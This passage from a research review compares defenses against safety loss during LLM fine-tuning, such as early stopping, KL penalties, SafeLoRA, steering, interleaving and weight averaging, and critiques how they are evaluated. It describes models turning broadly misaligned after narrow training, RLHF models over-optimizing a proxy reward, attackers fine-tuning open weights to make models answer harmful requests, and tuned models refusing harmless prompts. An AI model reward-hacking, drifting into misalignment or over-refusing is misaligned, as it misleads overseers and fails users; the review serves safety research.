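Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), from the group that discovered emergent misalignment, doubt that early stopping can serve as a mitigation in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on secure and insecure code, with five seeds each, and tested a checkpoint every 10 steps in runs of more than 300 steps. The two sets of models began to differ in misalignment at around step 40. They already differed by then in how often they wrote insecure code, but the ability to write it kept improving long afterward.

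Both groups of researchers therefore saw the task skill appear before the misalignment. They disagree about how much of the task is left to learn when misalignment begins, but that amount may vary between models. Their tests also differed. Betley and colleagues sampled answers and also measured the probability that the model gave to misaligned answers, which can reveal a shift before the model gives many such answers. Some of the checkpoints that Schreiber and Goldstein found safe might have failed that test.

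The training recipe could also matter. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong about work with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, the researcher Jason reports that the choice of optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) strongly affects emergent misalignment, while model size hardly matters. Schreiber and Goldstein found a clear correlation between model size and emergent misalignment, although the few largest models account for much of it. If the optimizer has a strong effect, a stopping point that is safe with one recipe may not be safe with another.

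None of this compares early stopping with a specialized defense. The obvious rival is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which uses an interpretability tool to find the internal features that correspond to unwanted concepts and removes them from the model's activations during training. Schreiber and Goldstein say CAFT cuts emergent misalignment about tenfold and offers a better trade-off between safety and task performance than early stopping, but they didn't run the two methods side by side. The evidence for CAFT comes from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, neither of which was among their 12 open models.

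Their case for early stopping is partly practical. CAFT requires access to the weights, a separate interpretability tool for each model, and people to work out what the features mean. Early stopping needs only saved checkpoints and a good test. It is unknown whether early stopping also matches CAFT's results. Testing this would require plotting checkpoints from an ordinary run and a CAFT run of the same model on the same axes.

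### When someone else sets the length of training

Early stopping protects a model only if the person who decides when to stop wants it to be safe. A company fine-tuning its own chatbot can choose an early checkpoint. A provider that fine-tunes models for customers could do the same, or limit the number of steps. But once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can train for as long as they like. There is also very little time to stop when the training data are openly harmful. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, five updates were enough to make Llama-2-7B-Chat answer half of the harmful requests.

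Early stopping can't replace a defense against attackers, since no attacker would choose to stop early. But comparing the two also tests explanations of how a defense works. Papers on defenses often claim that a method blocks harmful learning and leaves useful learning alone. If an undefended checkpoint with the same task performance is just as safe, the results don't support that claim, whoever controls the training.

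A prompt-based defense shows how the control works. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K math problems without a safety prompt, then added one when people used the model. The table shows the share of math problems the model solved and the share of 400 harmful requests for which its answer received the worst harmfulness grade.

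| Training | Safety prompt in use | Math accuracy | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| None | Yes | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Without safety prompt | No | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Without safety prompt | Yes | 30.0% | 1.1% |
| With safety prompt | Yes | 33.5% | 18.1% |

The third and fourth rows describe the same trained weights, so less training can't explain the difference between them. Stopping the run early and using the model without a safety prompt probably wouldn't match the fourth row either, because the fourth row's harmful-response rate of 1.1% is below the untouched model's 2.8%. Stopping the run in the last row early is a more plausible alternative. In that run, with the safety prompt, the harmful-response rate rose from 0% to 18.1% while accuracy rose from 6.5% to 33.5%. If some checkpoint reached 30% accuracy with a harmful-response rate of about 1%, stopping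 there would do as well as Lyu and colleagues' method.

Even a defense that only slows learning has some value against an attacker, who then has to train for longer. Such a defense should be compared with an undefended model under the same attack, at many points during training. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) makes this comparison with open chat models. It trains defended and undefended versions on the same 9,000 harmful examples, with the same settings, for 3,375 steps. It measures harmfulness and general ability along the way and calls the results cost curves.

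If an undefended model reaches some level of harm after 100 training steps and a defended one reaches it after 300, the defense has tripled the number of steps an attacker needs. A paper can fairly claim that, but this is a weaker claim than saying the defense prevents the harm. The difference showed up in *BLOCK-EM* (2026), where a method that suppressed emergent misalignment for one epoch stopped working when training continued.

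### The KL penalty in reinforcement learning

An earlier comparison of this kind concerned reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to make chatbots helpful and polite. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which one people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is imperfect, with enough training the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well without being good, which researchers call over-optimization.

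The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the quantity to maximize as the average of

r(x, y) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what this penalty achieves. To avoid paying for thousands of human judgments, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then trained language models to score highly on a proxy. The gold score showed whether the answers actually improved.

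Without a penalty, the gold score rose at first and then fell. The curve roughly followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL,

and a and b are constants that they fitted to the data. The slope of this curve is a − b − b log d, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. That is the best place to stop, and training beyond it makes the answers worse. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The formula therefore also describes, approximately, how quality changes over a training run.

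Gao and colleagues then repeated the training with penalties of several strengths. The penalty only made training settle closer to the starting model, an effect they call "akin to early stopping". At any given distance from that model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so an unpenalized run stopped at the same distance would have scored as well.

At the same distance, the penalized models scored higher on the proxy but no higher on the gold model. A researcher with only the proxy score would have concluded that the penalty beat early stopping. This mistake is easy to make in real RLHF because there is no gold model to check against.

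Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. They tested the penalty with one size each of language model and reward model, and their training algorithm already limited how fast the model could change. The penalty also lets training settle by itself, so nobody has to choose when to stop, a practical advantage that the gold score doesn't measure.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts that the KL penalty adds little to stopping at a chosen KL distance, but points out that the penalized model's higher proxy score must mean it has learned to behave differently, so two models with the same gold score may still generalize in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, states that a larger penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL distance, although training may take more steps. This contradicts the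 2022 experiment, where the gap between proxy and gold scores was larger with the penalty. Given the warning about training settings, both could be right in different conditions.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compares the penalty with other ways to reduce how much a model forgets of its earlier skills during RLHF. Larger penalties reduced the forgetting somewhat, but averaging the model's weights from before and after training gave a much better trade-off. Like early stopping, averaging is a simple baseline that leaves the model closer to its starting point.

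A penalty can also prevent useful learning. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems, with three seeds per setting. Without a penalty, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. It reached 87.7% with β = 0.1 and 78.3% with β = 0.3, but fell to 61.3% with β = 1. The experiment did not measure safety, so it does not show whether an unpenalized run stopped at 88% would have been as safe as the run with β = 0.1.

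## How can safer learning be told apart from less learning?

Most defenses have a strength setting, such as the weight of a penalty or the share of safety examples, and almost any defense can look safe if that setting is high enough to hold back learning. Researchers therefore need a fair way to compare two defenses, or a defense with plain fine-tuning. They have matched the models' task performance, compared methods over a whole range of strengths, and matched how much of a harmless habit each method blocks.

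### Equal task performance

If two models solve the same share of math problems, a difference in harm probably doesn't come from one having learned less math. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that studies of fine-tuning and safety should always start from a target for task performance like this one, because researchers otherwise choose their settings arbitrarily. They give the example of the papers that introduced SafeLoRA and SaLoRA, two widely cited defenses, which differ in the layers trained, the LoRA rank, the learning rate, the number of epochs, the harmful questions and the model that judges the answers. Safety studies can choose settings by how well the model does the task, as companies usually do.

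They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion, all of them open. They trained each model separately on five harmless datasets. Four were GSM8K, ARC (multiple-choice school science), Science10k (science questions with written reasoning) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). The fifth, Alpaca, gives no task score because its tasks have no single right answer.

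For each pair of model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings, using a rank of 16 or 64 and training either two matrices in each attention layer or all the linear layers. They trained for five epochs with each setting and tested the model after every epoch, for a total of 20 checkpoints per pair. Every checkpoint answered 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled the answers safe or unsafe.

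The most accurate checkpoint generally came from the last epoch, and by then safety had usually recovered from its early decline. Both 8-billion-parameter models were on average about as safe as before fine-tuning. Qwen-4B, which started with a harmful-response rate of 27%, had become safer, and only Llama-1B had become more harmful. The cause of the recovery is unknown.

### SafeLoRA at equal accuracy

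Vishnubhotla and colleagues then tested SafeLoRA, which edits the weights after training. They could therefore apply the edit to a model trained with plain LoRA and directly compare the model before and after.

SafeLoRA starts from the difference between the weights of the aligned model and those of the same model before alignment. For one weight matrix, call this difference V. Kaczér and colleagues, who also tested the method in an early version of their study, write the next step as

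C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖,

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. If ΔW is the weight change from fine-tuning, CΔW keeps mainly the part that lies in directions where alignment had changed the model a lot. SafeLoRA measures how closely CΔW points in the same direction as ΔW, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, it replaces ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise it leaves ΔW alone.

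As an invented example, let V be a 2 × 2 matrix with 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then ‖V‖ is about 0.82, and C has 0.78 and 0.05 on its diagonal. A weight change of (1, 1) becomes (0.78, 0.05), and the cosine similarity between them is 0.75. Because this is below a threshold of 0.8, SafeLoRA would replace the first change with the second, removing about a fifth of the change in the first direction and nearly all of it in the second. If the model had stored its new arithmetic skills in the second direction, they would be lost too. SafeLoRA could therefore reduce harm just by undoing much of the training.

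The results for Llama-8B on two of the datasets point in opposite directions.

| Llama-8B checkpoint | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K harm | Science10k accuracy | Science10k harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.94% | 5.11% | 48.07% | 5.11% |
| Plain LoRA, most accurate | 68.46% | 6.93% | 74.07% | 3.62% |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.73% | 2.50% | 67.73% | 3.29% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.78% | 3.18% | 69.93% | 6.72% |

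On GSM8K, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint cuts harm by almost two thirds but keeps only 17% of plain LoRA's accuracy gain. That result alone would be consistent with SafeLoRA undoing the training. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint, however, keeps 97% of the gain with less than half of plain LoRA's harm. Its accuracy is 0.7 points lower than plain LoRA's, which is within the noise for 1,319 test problems, while the difference in harm is about five standard errors. It is also safer than the model was before fine-tuning, which smaller weight changes would not easily explain. So on this model and task, SafeLoRA is safer than plain LoRA at about the same accuracy.

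On Science10k, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint is four points less accurate than plain LoRA and nearly twice as harmful. The safest checkpoint is more than six points less accurate than plain LoRA, and its reduction in harm is too small to distinguish from noise. Plain fine-tuning had already made the model safer than it was at the start, so a defense had little harm left to remove.

Accuracy scores are available for 16 pairs of model and task. In five of them, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint is less harmful than the most accurate plain LoRA checkpoint and at least as accurate. In another five it is more harmful and less accurate, and in the remaining six it is less harmful but also less accurate. A few of these differences are tiny. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that SafeLoRA makes the two Llama models safer but less capable. That is true of the safest checkpoints, but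 the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoints for Llama-8B on Science10k and BoolQ were more harmful than those trained with plain LoRA.

The published comparison also reports two SafeLoRA checkpoints, the safest and the most accurate, but only the most accurate of plain LoRA's 20. If one of the other 19 had 68% accuracy and 3% harm on GSM8K, SafeLoRA's advantage there would disappear. SafeLoRA's safest checkpoint also looks slightly safer than it is, because it was chosen for having the lowest of many noisy harm scores. However, the search for the best SafeLoRA checkpoint varied rank, layers and epochs but not the threshold τ, so a better threshold might have improved its results on Science10k.

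### How equal accuracy can mislead

The largest improvement in the SafeLoRA results is probably due in part to measurement error. After training on ARC with plain LoRA, Qwen-4B had 86.9% accuracy and a harmful-response rate of 48.7%. With SafeLoRA, the most accurate checkpoint had similar accuracy, at 85.9%, but a harmful-response rate of 5.8%, which is 88% lower.

The right answer to an ARC question is a single letter, and models trained on ARC began to answer harmful requests with single letters. The Llama Guard classifier marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm. It also marked a Llama-8B trained on BoolQ as unsafe for replying "FALSE" to a request for help with destroying evidence. SafeLoRA partly restored the models' ability to write coherent answers after training on ARC and BoolQ, so some of the apparent safety gain may only reflect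 fewer such answers for Llama Guard to misclassify.

To detect the problem, Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when another language model (here GPT-2) predicts a text poorly. Qwen-4B checkpoints with higher perplexity also tended to have higher measured harm. The researchers recommend reporting perplexity alongside every safety score. Multiple-choice accuracy would not have revealed that the models had stopped writing sentences.

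On easy tasks, two models can also have nearly the same score after learning very different amounts. Qwen-8B, for example, answered 87.3% of BoolQ questions correctly before fine-tuning and 91.3% afterward, a gain of only four points. Some of a gain may also come from learning the expected answer format, because a scoring program can fail to recognize a correct answer in an unexpected format. A matched score is more informative if the original model does badly at the task for reasons other than format and the undefended model is still improving at the time of the comparison.

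### Comparing defenses at many strengths

Matching methods at one level of performance also doesn't show whether the result would hold at another. Drawing a trade-off curve for each method allows comparison across levels. Kaczér and colleagues provide data for such curves in their study of defenses against emergent misalignment.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one epoch on 5,400 examples of insecure code, or of bad legal, medical or security advice. Then they measured how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions and to new questions from the training domain. The rate on the training domain serves as the task score. They counted a misaligned answer only if it was also coherent.

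The defenses were of five kinds. Two were the KL penalty and inoculation prompting, whose requests for bad behavior appear only during training. The other three work as follows:

- LDIFS penalizes the squared distance between the internal activations of the trained model and those of the original.
- Preventative steering adds a vector associated with "evil" behavior to the activations during training and removes it afterward. The aim is that the model no longer needs to change its own weights in that direction to fit the data.
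- Interleaving mixes harmless instructions and answers into the training data. An improved version, Interleaving++, leaves out refusals and picks examples that an aligned model finds much more predictable than a misaligned one does.

The table gives averages over the four datasets. Both versions of interleaving added 5% more data.

| Method | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned in the training domain |
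|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| Interleaving | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0% | 36.3% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |

The last four methods look about equally good on the general questions. But in the training domain, the KL penalty prevented nearly half of the misaligned answers and steering prevented more than a third, while neither version of interleaving prevented a noticeable number. Less learning could therefore explain some of the benefit of the KL penalty and steering, but not the benefit of interleaving.

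These averages use one strength for each method. Kaczér and colleagues also trained models with several values of λ, the weight of the KL penalty, and for code those results lead to a different conclusion than the averages do. "General" and "domain" below are the shares of misaligned answers to each kind of question.

| Method | Code, general | Code, domain | Medical, general | Medical, domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
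| Undefended | 4.0% | 51.6% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL, λ = 0.01 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| KL, λ = 0.03 | 0.5% | 50.2% | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| KL, λ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 25.7% | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| KL, λ = 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Interleaving++ | 0.3% | 52.8% | 1.5% | 52.4% |

On code, a KL penalty of 0.03 removed 87% of the general misalignment and left the learning of insecure code almost intact. The main comparison used 0.1, which hardly reduced misalignment any further but halved the task score, so the KL penalty looks much less selective there than it can be.

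No tested penalty strength did the same on medical advice. With a penalty of 0.03, the model learned the task as well as the undefended one, but 10.3% of its general answers were misaligned, compared with 1.5% for Interleaving++ at about the same task score. Interleaving is clearly better here, whichever penalty in the table is used.

Even a full curve for each defense can leave out the most important comparison, which is with early stopping. These results include the undefended model only at the end of its training, so they compare the defenses with one another but not with an earlier checkpoint of that model. Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments suggest that such a checkpoint could be a strong baseline on code but a weak one on medical advice.

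Chance also affects the comparison, because each of these scores comes from a single run. A method tested at ten strengths is more likely to get a lucky result than one tested at two, so a reader who looks only at the best results will favor it. Rerunning the chosen strength with new random seeds would correct for this.

A steering strength that works well for one model may work poorly for another. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the same strength cut misaligned medical answers in the training domain from 64.3% to 3.2%, so it blocked nearly all of the narrow learning. Interleaving++ with 5% extra data left 7.9% of general answers misaligned after medical training. With 50% extra data, this fell to 0.4%, and the model still learned the narrow task nearly as well as it did without a defense.

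### Harmless tasks as a control

If a model trained with a defense scores low on giving bad medical advice, the defense may be blocking harmful lessons in particular or learning in general. To find out which, Kaczér and colleagues trained models on harmless tasks with the same defenses.

They invented one of the tasks, OpSwap, in which arithmetic symbols change their meanings. Under the ordinary rules, (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 10. If plus and times swap meanings, 4 + 2 becomes 8, 8 × 2 becomes 10, and the answer is 8. A harder version also swaps minus and division, and the hardest rotates the meanings of all four symbols. The other task, FoQA, consists of questions in Faroese about a given text. Faroese has about 70,000 speakers and rarely appears in chatbot training data.

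| Method | Ordinary arithmetic | Plus and times swapped | Both pairs swapped | All four changed | Faroese questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Undefended | 37.0% | 30.0% | 34.3% | 37.7% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty | 48.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| LDIFS | 36.0% | 29.4% | 34.9% | 37.7% | 39.5% |
| Preventative steering | 36.8% | 34.9% | 31.8% | 39.2% | 48.8% |
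| Inoculation prompting | 35.9% | 34.6% | 33.9% | 38.4% | 43.0% |
| Interleaving++ | 37.1% | 36.1% | 32.5% | 38.5% | 40.3% |

The model learned none of the three altered versions of arithmetic with the KL penalty, but with the other defenses it learned them about as well as the undefended model did. The penalty grows when the model gives high probability to answers that were unlikely under the original model, as the correct answers in altered arithmetic usually were.

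The Faroese results show that the penalty doesn't block everything new. The model went from 0% to 44.6%, slightly better than without a defense. FoQA's answers are phrases copied from the text, so the original model may already have assigned them fairly high probability, even though it never gave them in the required form. It's unclear how many real customers' tasks resemble altered arithmetic. These runs used only a penalty of 0.1, and a weaker one might have let the model learn OpSwap.

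Preventative steering reduced the learning of bad advice without impairing learning on the harmless tasks. A general slowdown in learning therefore can't explain its effect on the misaligned datasets.

Reinforcement learning gave the opposite result. In the runs on math problems described earlier, training without a defense raised accuracy to about 91%. With steering at strength 1, the model ended at 66.0%, no better than before training, and at strength 5 it fell to 38.3%. Inoculation prompting and interleaving did not impede learning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, and a model steered toward evil may write too few good ones to learn from. Results from a harmless control task therefore apply only to the kind of training in which researchers used it.

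### Equal side cost and the caps criterion

The harmless tasks in these tests came in separate datasets, but in practice one example can contain both something useful and something harmful. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) used such mixed examples to compare preventative steering with inoculation prompting. Their test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 4,681 examples in which an assistant gives malicious advice.

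The two defenses have strength settings with no common scale. Steering replaces the activations h at one layer with

h + εv,

where v is the average activation for evil answers minus the average for ordinary ones, and ε is the strength. For inoculation prompting, the setting is the number of different prompts that ask for evil behavior. The training program picks one at random for each example, and the defense is strongest when there is only one to pick. It isn't obvious whether three prompts are stronger or weaker than ε = 2.

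To match the settings, Grant and colleagues put every answer in the training data into capital letters. The data then taught a bad trait and a harmless style at once, and a selective defense should block the first while letting the model learn the second. They call their rule the caps criterion:

1. Find the smallest number of prompts with which the model still learns at least half as much capitalization as the undefended model.
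2. Choose the steering strength whose capitalization is closest to that.

They fixed the rule before seeing its outcome, and used one set of questions to choose the settings and another to report the results. A program counted the capital letters, so this part of the test didn't depend on a judge model. Another model rated how evil the answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Setting | Evil score | Capital letters |
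|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 1 prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| 3 prompts (matched) | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| 5 prompts | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| Steering, ε = 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| Steering, ε = 2 (matched) | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Steering, ε = 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Steering, ε = 6 | 4.3 | 4.1% |

With a single prompt, the model picked up almost none of the harmless style. Its share of capitals was 2.4%, about the same as in ordinary writing. Strong steering suppressed the style in the same way. The evil score doesn't measure this loss, so on that score alone the prompt seems to be a nearly perfect defense.

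An earlier version of the paper used five prompts and ε = 1.5 but didn't explain either choice. Steering looks 16 points better at those settings, but at the matched settings the two defenses prevent the trait equally well.

The earlier settings also happened to let through similar amounts of capitalization, 82.2% and 80.5%, so the mismatch in strength doesn't fully explain the difference. Steering blocked more of the evil trait when most of the capitalization got through, but not when only about half did. The result of matching methods by how much wanted learning they block therefore depends on how much loss the researchers accept, and requiring at least half to get through is a convention.

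Another difference that held up is that steering can remove an evil trait that a model already has, while inoculation prompting does so weakly or not at all. Grant and colleagues took a model with an evil score of 91.7 and trained it further on evil data. Steering at ε = 2 left the score 61 points lower than undefended training did, while inoculation with 1 to 10 prompts lowered it by at most 1.6 points. The researchers varied the strength of both methods, so a poor choice of setting can't explain this gap. In a model that began with a score of 34.3, steering nearly eliminated the trait, while single prompts left the score 4.8 points below undefended training on average.

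Grant and colleagues also used the capital-letter results to narrow their conclusion about how inoculation prompting works. A model might learn the bad behavior but tie it to the training prompt, and so behave well without that prompt. In the earlier version, they argued against this as a full explanation because prompts unrelated to evil gave little protection. In the new tests, random facts and neutral instructions still left at least 92% of the evil behavior, but one prompt that asked only for capital letters left 18%. They now conclude that an arbitrary prompt doesn't work as a defense, but they no longer rule out that models partly tie what they learn to the prompt. If models do this, one that writes normally in the test may have learned to use capitals but do so only when it sees that prompt. The measured side effect would then be a loss of useful behavior in ordinary use, but the model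 would not necessarily have learned less.

The match also depends on the length of training. With three evil prompts, the model capitalized 9% as much as the undefended model after one epoch and 51% as much after three. Someone who measured only after the first epoch would conclude that the defense blocks nearly all of the capitalization.

Results also differ on other models. On Llama-3.1-8B, a single prompt cut the evil score from 93.4 to 2.5 and left capitals at 83%, so it was highly selective there. The nearest steering strength left capitals at 97% but the evil score at 49.1. The match is loose because the researchers tested only a few steering strengths, and prompting reduced capitals more.

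In four of the nine other settings they tried, they couldn't apply the rule. When the trait was talking like a pirate, or writing in capitals (with Spanish as the harmless habit), every number of prompts blocked the harmless habit too. When the trait was speaking Spanish or being optimistic, the undefended model barely learned the harmless habit of writing in capitals from the 1,000 examples available, so there was no side effect to measure.

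Steering also looks better on the separate harmless tasks than on the caps test. Kaczér and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steered at strength 5, learned altered arithmetic about as well as it did without a defense. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, the same model learned little capitalization at strength 3 and almost none at strength 6. The training settings differed, but a likely reason is that the capitals appeared only inside evil answers, whereas the arithmetic data contained nothing harmful. The arithmetic result is more relevant to a company whose useful examples are mostly clean. If the useful examples also contain bad behavior, steering strong enough to block that behavior may also block much of what the company wanted to teach.

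## Are the baselines tuned as carefully as the defenses?

Plain fine-tuning has its own hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. Researchers often tune hyperparameters for their own method but run competing methods only once, with settings copied from earlier work. This uneven tuning can distort the comparison. If the undefended model's learning rate is too high, the model loses more safety than it had to, and the defense looks more useful than it is. If researchers test a simple remedy at a bad setting, it looks weaker than it is, and a complicated method seems necessary.

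In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured how common the problem is outside safety, in research on LoRA. Of 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA, 46 reported results at a single fixed learning rate. Lee and colleagues then reran nine of the improved versions and plain LoRA over a wide range of settings. With a suitable learning rate for each method, all ten peaked within one or two percentage points of each other.

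A comparison can be unfair even when every method gets the same settings, because methods need different learning rates. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, worked best at about a tenth of plain LoRA's best rate. Another variant, LoRA-GA, starts with gradients about 100 times larger than plain LoRA's, so it can learn at rates where plain LoRA barely changes. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that at a rate of 10⁻⁶, LoRA-GA solved 64.1% of GSM8K problems and plain LoRA solved 52.8%. Over the full range of rates, however, plain LoRA's best score was higher than those of most variants meant to improve on it.

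### Tuning the undefended model

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) asked how much alignment erosion comes from poor fine-tuning settings. They trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless data, with a default learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 8. Then they varied the learning rate, the batch size and gradient accumulation, which combines several batches into one update. They ran the slower settings for more epochs so that any gain in safety would not come simply from the model learning less.

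To measure harm, they sent each model 520 harmful requests and counted an answer as safe if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal". They measured task performance with MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o grades from 1 to 10. The table also includes rehearsal, which mixes stored safety examples into the training data, and their own weight-averaging method.

| Method | Dolly, harm | Dolly, MT-Bench | Alpaca, harm | Alpaca, MT-Bench |
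|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 15.96% | 4.46 | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| Tuned settings | 4.62% | 4.89 | 8.08% | 4.67 |
| Rehearsal | 4.81% | 4.30 | 9.81% | 4.97 |
| Weight averaging | 2.70% | 4.33 | 3.08% | 5.38 |

On Dolly, tuned settings alone removed 71% of the harmful answers, without any safety data. Rehearsal removed 70%, which would look like a strong result only next to the default model. None of these runs combines rehearsal with the tuned settings, so using both might remove more.

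The default may also have involved an unusually large number of updates. Kim and colleagues say they took it from Qi and colleagues, whose Alpaca run made about 400 updates. But Kim and colleagues trained on two processors with 8 examples each, which comes to about 3,100 updates per epoch of Alpaca if they didn't use gradient accumulation.

The benefit of tuning was smaller on other tests. The tuned settings lowered harm from 8.6% to 5.0% on a second set of harmful requests, and from 57.5% to 48.9% on a set of jailbreaks. Kim and colleagues don't mention using separate requests to choose the settings, so the 4.62% may partly result from picking the best of many runs on the same test.

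MT-Bench is also a poor measure of what a model learned from Dolly or Alpaca. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 5.40 on MT-Bench before fine-tuning, 3.92 after training on Alpaca and 3.36 after training on Dolly. If fine-tuning lowers the score, a model that learns nothing scores highest. The tuned model's score of 4.89 therefore doesn't show that it learned as much as the default model, which scored 4.46. The error on unseen Dolly examples would be a better test.

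### Is weight averaging just a smaller update?

Kim and colleagues' own method keeps a running average of the weights during training:

θ̄ₜ = η θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − η) θₜ.

Here θₜ is the model's weights after step t, θ̄ₜ is the average, and η is the share kept from the previous average. The main experiments reportedly use η = 0.1, but a separate comparison of settings lists the 2.70% result under η = 0.25.

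Taken literally, the formula has little effect at η = 0.25. If the weights move steadily, the average trails them by η/(1 − η) steps, or a third of a step. After ten steps, the original weights make up only about a millionth of the average. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) recommends a value of 0.9999, which makes the average trail by about 10,000 steps. *EMA Without the Lag* (Block and Zhang, 2025) describes this delay as a drawback of averaging, because old weights hold the model back. A heavily averaged model therefore partly resembles an earlier checkpoint, but a lag of a third of a step could hardly cut harm from 16% to 3%.

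Perhaps each training step instead started from the average. If a step changes the weights by u, the new average is

η θ̄ + (1 − η)(θ̄ + u) = θ̄ + (1 − η)u.

That is the same as multiplying the update by 1 − η, so η = 0.25 would amount to a 25% lower learning rate. But then it should hardly matter how often the program averages, yet harm was 2.70% when it averaged at every step, 12.12% when it averaged every five steps, and 12.69% every ten.

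A third possibility, which fits that pattern better, is that the program moves the weights a fraction η of the way back to where training began after every step. Kim and colleagues describe the method as drawing on the original model's weights. This version would strictly limit how far the model can move. With equal updates u, the total change would level off at u(1 − η)/η, or three updates' worth at η = 0.25. Pulling back only every ten steps would allow thirty updates' worth, and so more harm. But this doesn't explain why MT-Bench fell to 3.29 at η = 0.4, where the model should have stayed even closer to its start.

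Whichever version Kim and colleagues used, a simpler method came close to the same result. When they moved the fine-tuned model's weights halfway back to the original ones, harm fell below 3% and the MT-Bench score stayed fairly steady. Models whose weights had changed more also tended to be more harmful. Both results suggest that the size of the weight change matters more than the averaging.

An L2 penalty, which discourages large weight changes, should then have helped too. But it left harm at 14.42% on Dolly and at 18.46% on Alpaca, exactly the default model's rate. The most likely explanation is that the penalty was too weak. Kim and colleagues report results for three values of η but only one version of the penalty, so their comparison may have the same uneven tuning that they found in other work.

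### Where tuning is not enough

Tuning the settings left more harm in two smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Phi-3-3B. Kim and colleagues compared it there with A-GEM, a stricter form of rehearsal. At each step, A-GEM computes the task gradient g and the gradient s on stored safety examples. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, it replaces g with

g − (g·s / s·s) s,

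which removes the part of the update that would undo the safety training. The table shows harm on the 520 requests after training on Dolly. It also shows the score on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, where higher is better.

| Model and test | Default | Tuned | A-GEM | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, harm | 15.96% | 4.62% | 0.58% | 2.50% |
| Llama 7B, harmless prompts | 80.5 | 74.8 | 67.6 | 80.0 |
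| Qwen 3B, harm | 63.46% | 13.27% | 2.50% | 3.08% |
| Qwen 3B, harmless prompts | 88.6 | 80.0 | 78.6 | 87.6 |
| Phi 3B, harm | 49.04% | 18.27% | 4.62% | 1.54% |
| Phi 3B, harmless prompts | 82.9 | 77.6 | 76.7 | 78.6 |

(The 2.50% for Llama with weight averaging is the result that appears elsewhere as 2.70%.)

For Qwen, tuning removed 79% of the harmful answers, but the tuned model still gave five times as many as the A-GEM model, so the stored safety examples prevented harmful answers that better settings didn't. In *Unforgotten Safety*, a later study by several of the same researchers, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested three tasks and three model families and also found that methods of this type left models safer than standard fine-tuning did.

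Tuning also lowered the score on harmless prompts by 5 to 9 points, probably because the tuned models refused more often. The comparison leaves out the original models, so it's unclear whether tuning preserved their caution or increased it. A-GEM lowered the harmless-prompt score further on all three models. Weight averaging had the best combination of results on Llama, and on Qwen it nearly matched A-GEM's safety while scoring nine points higher on harmless prompts.

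### Full fine-tuning or LoRA

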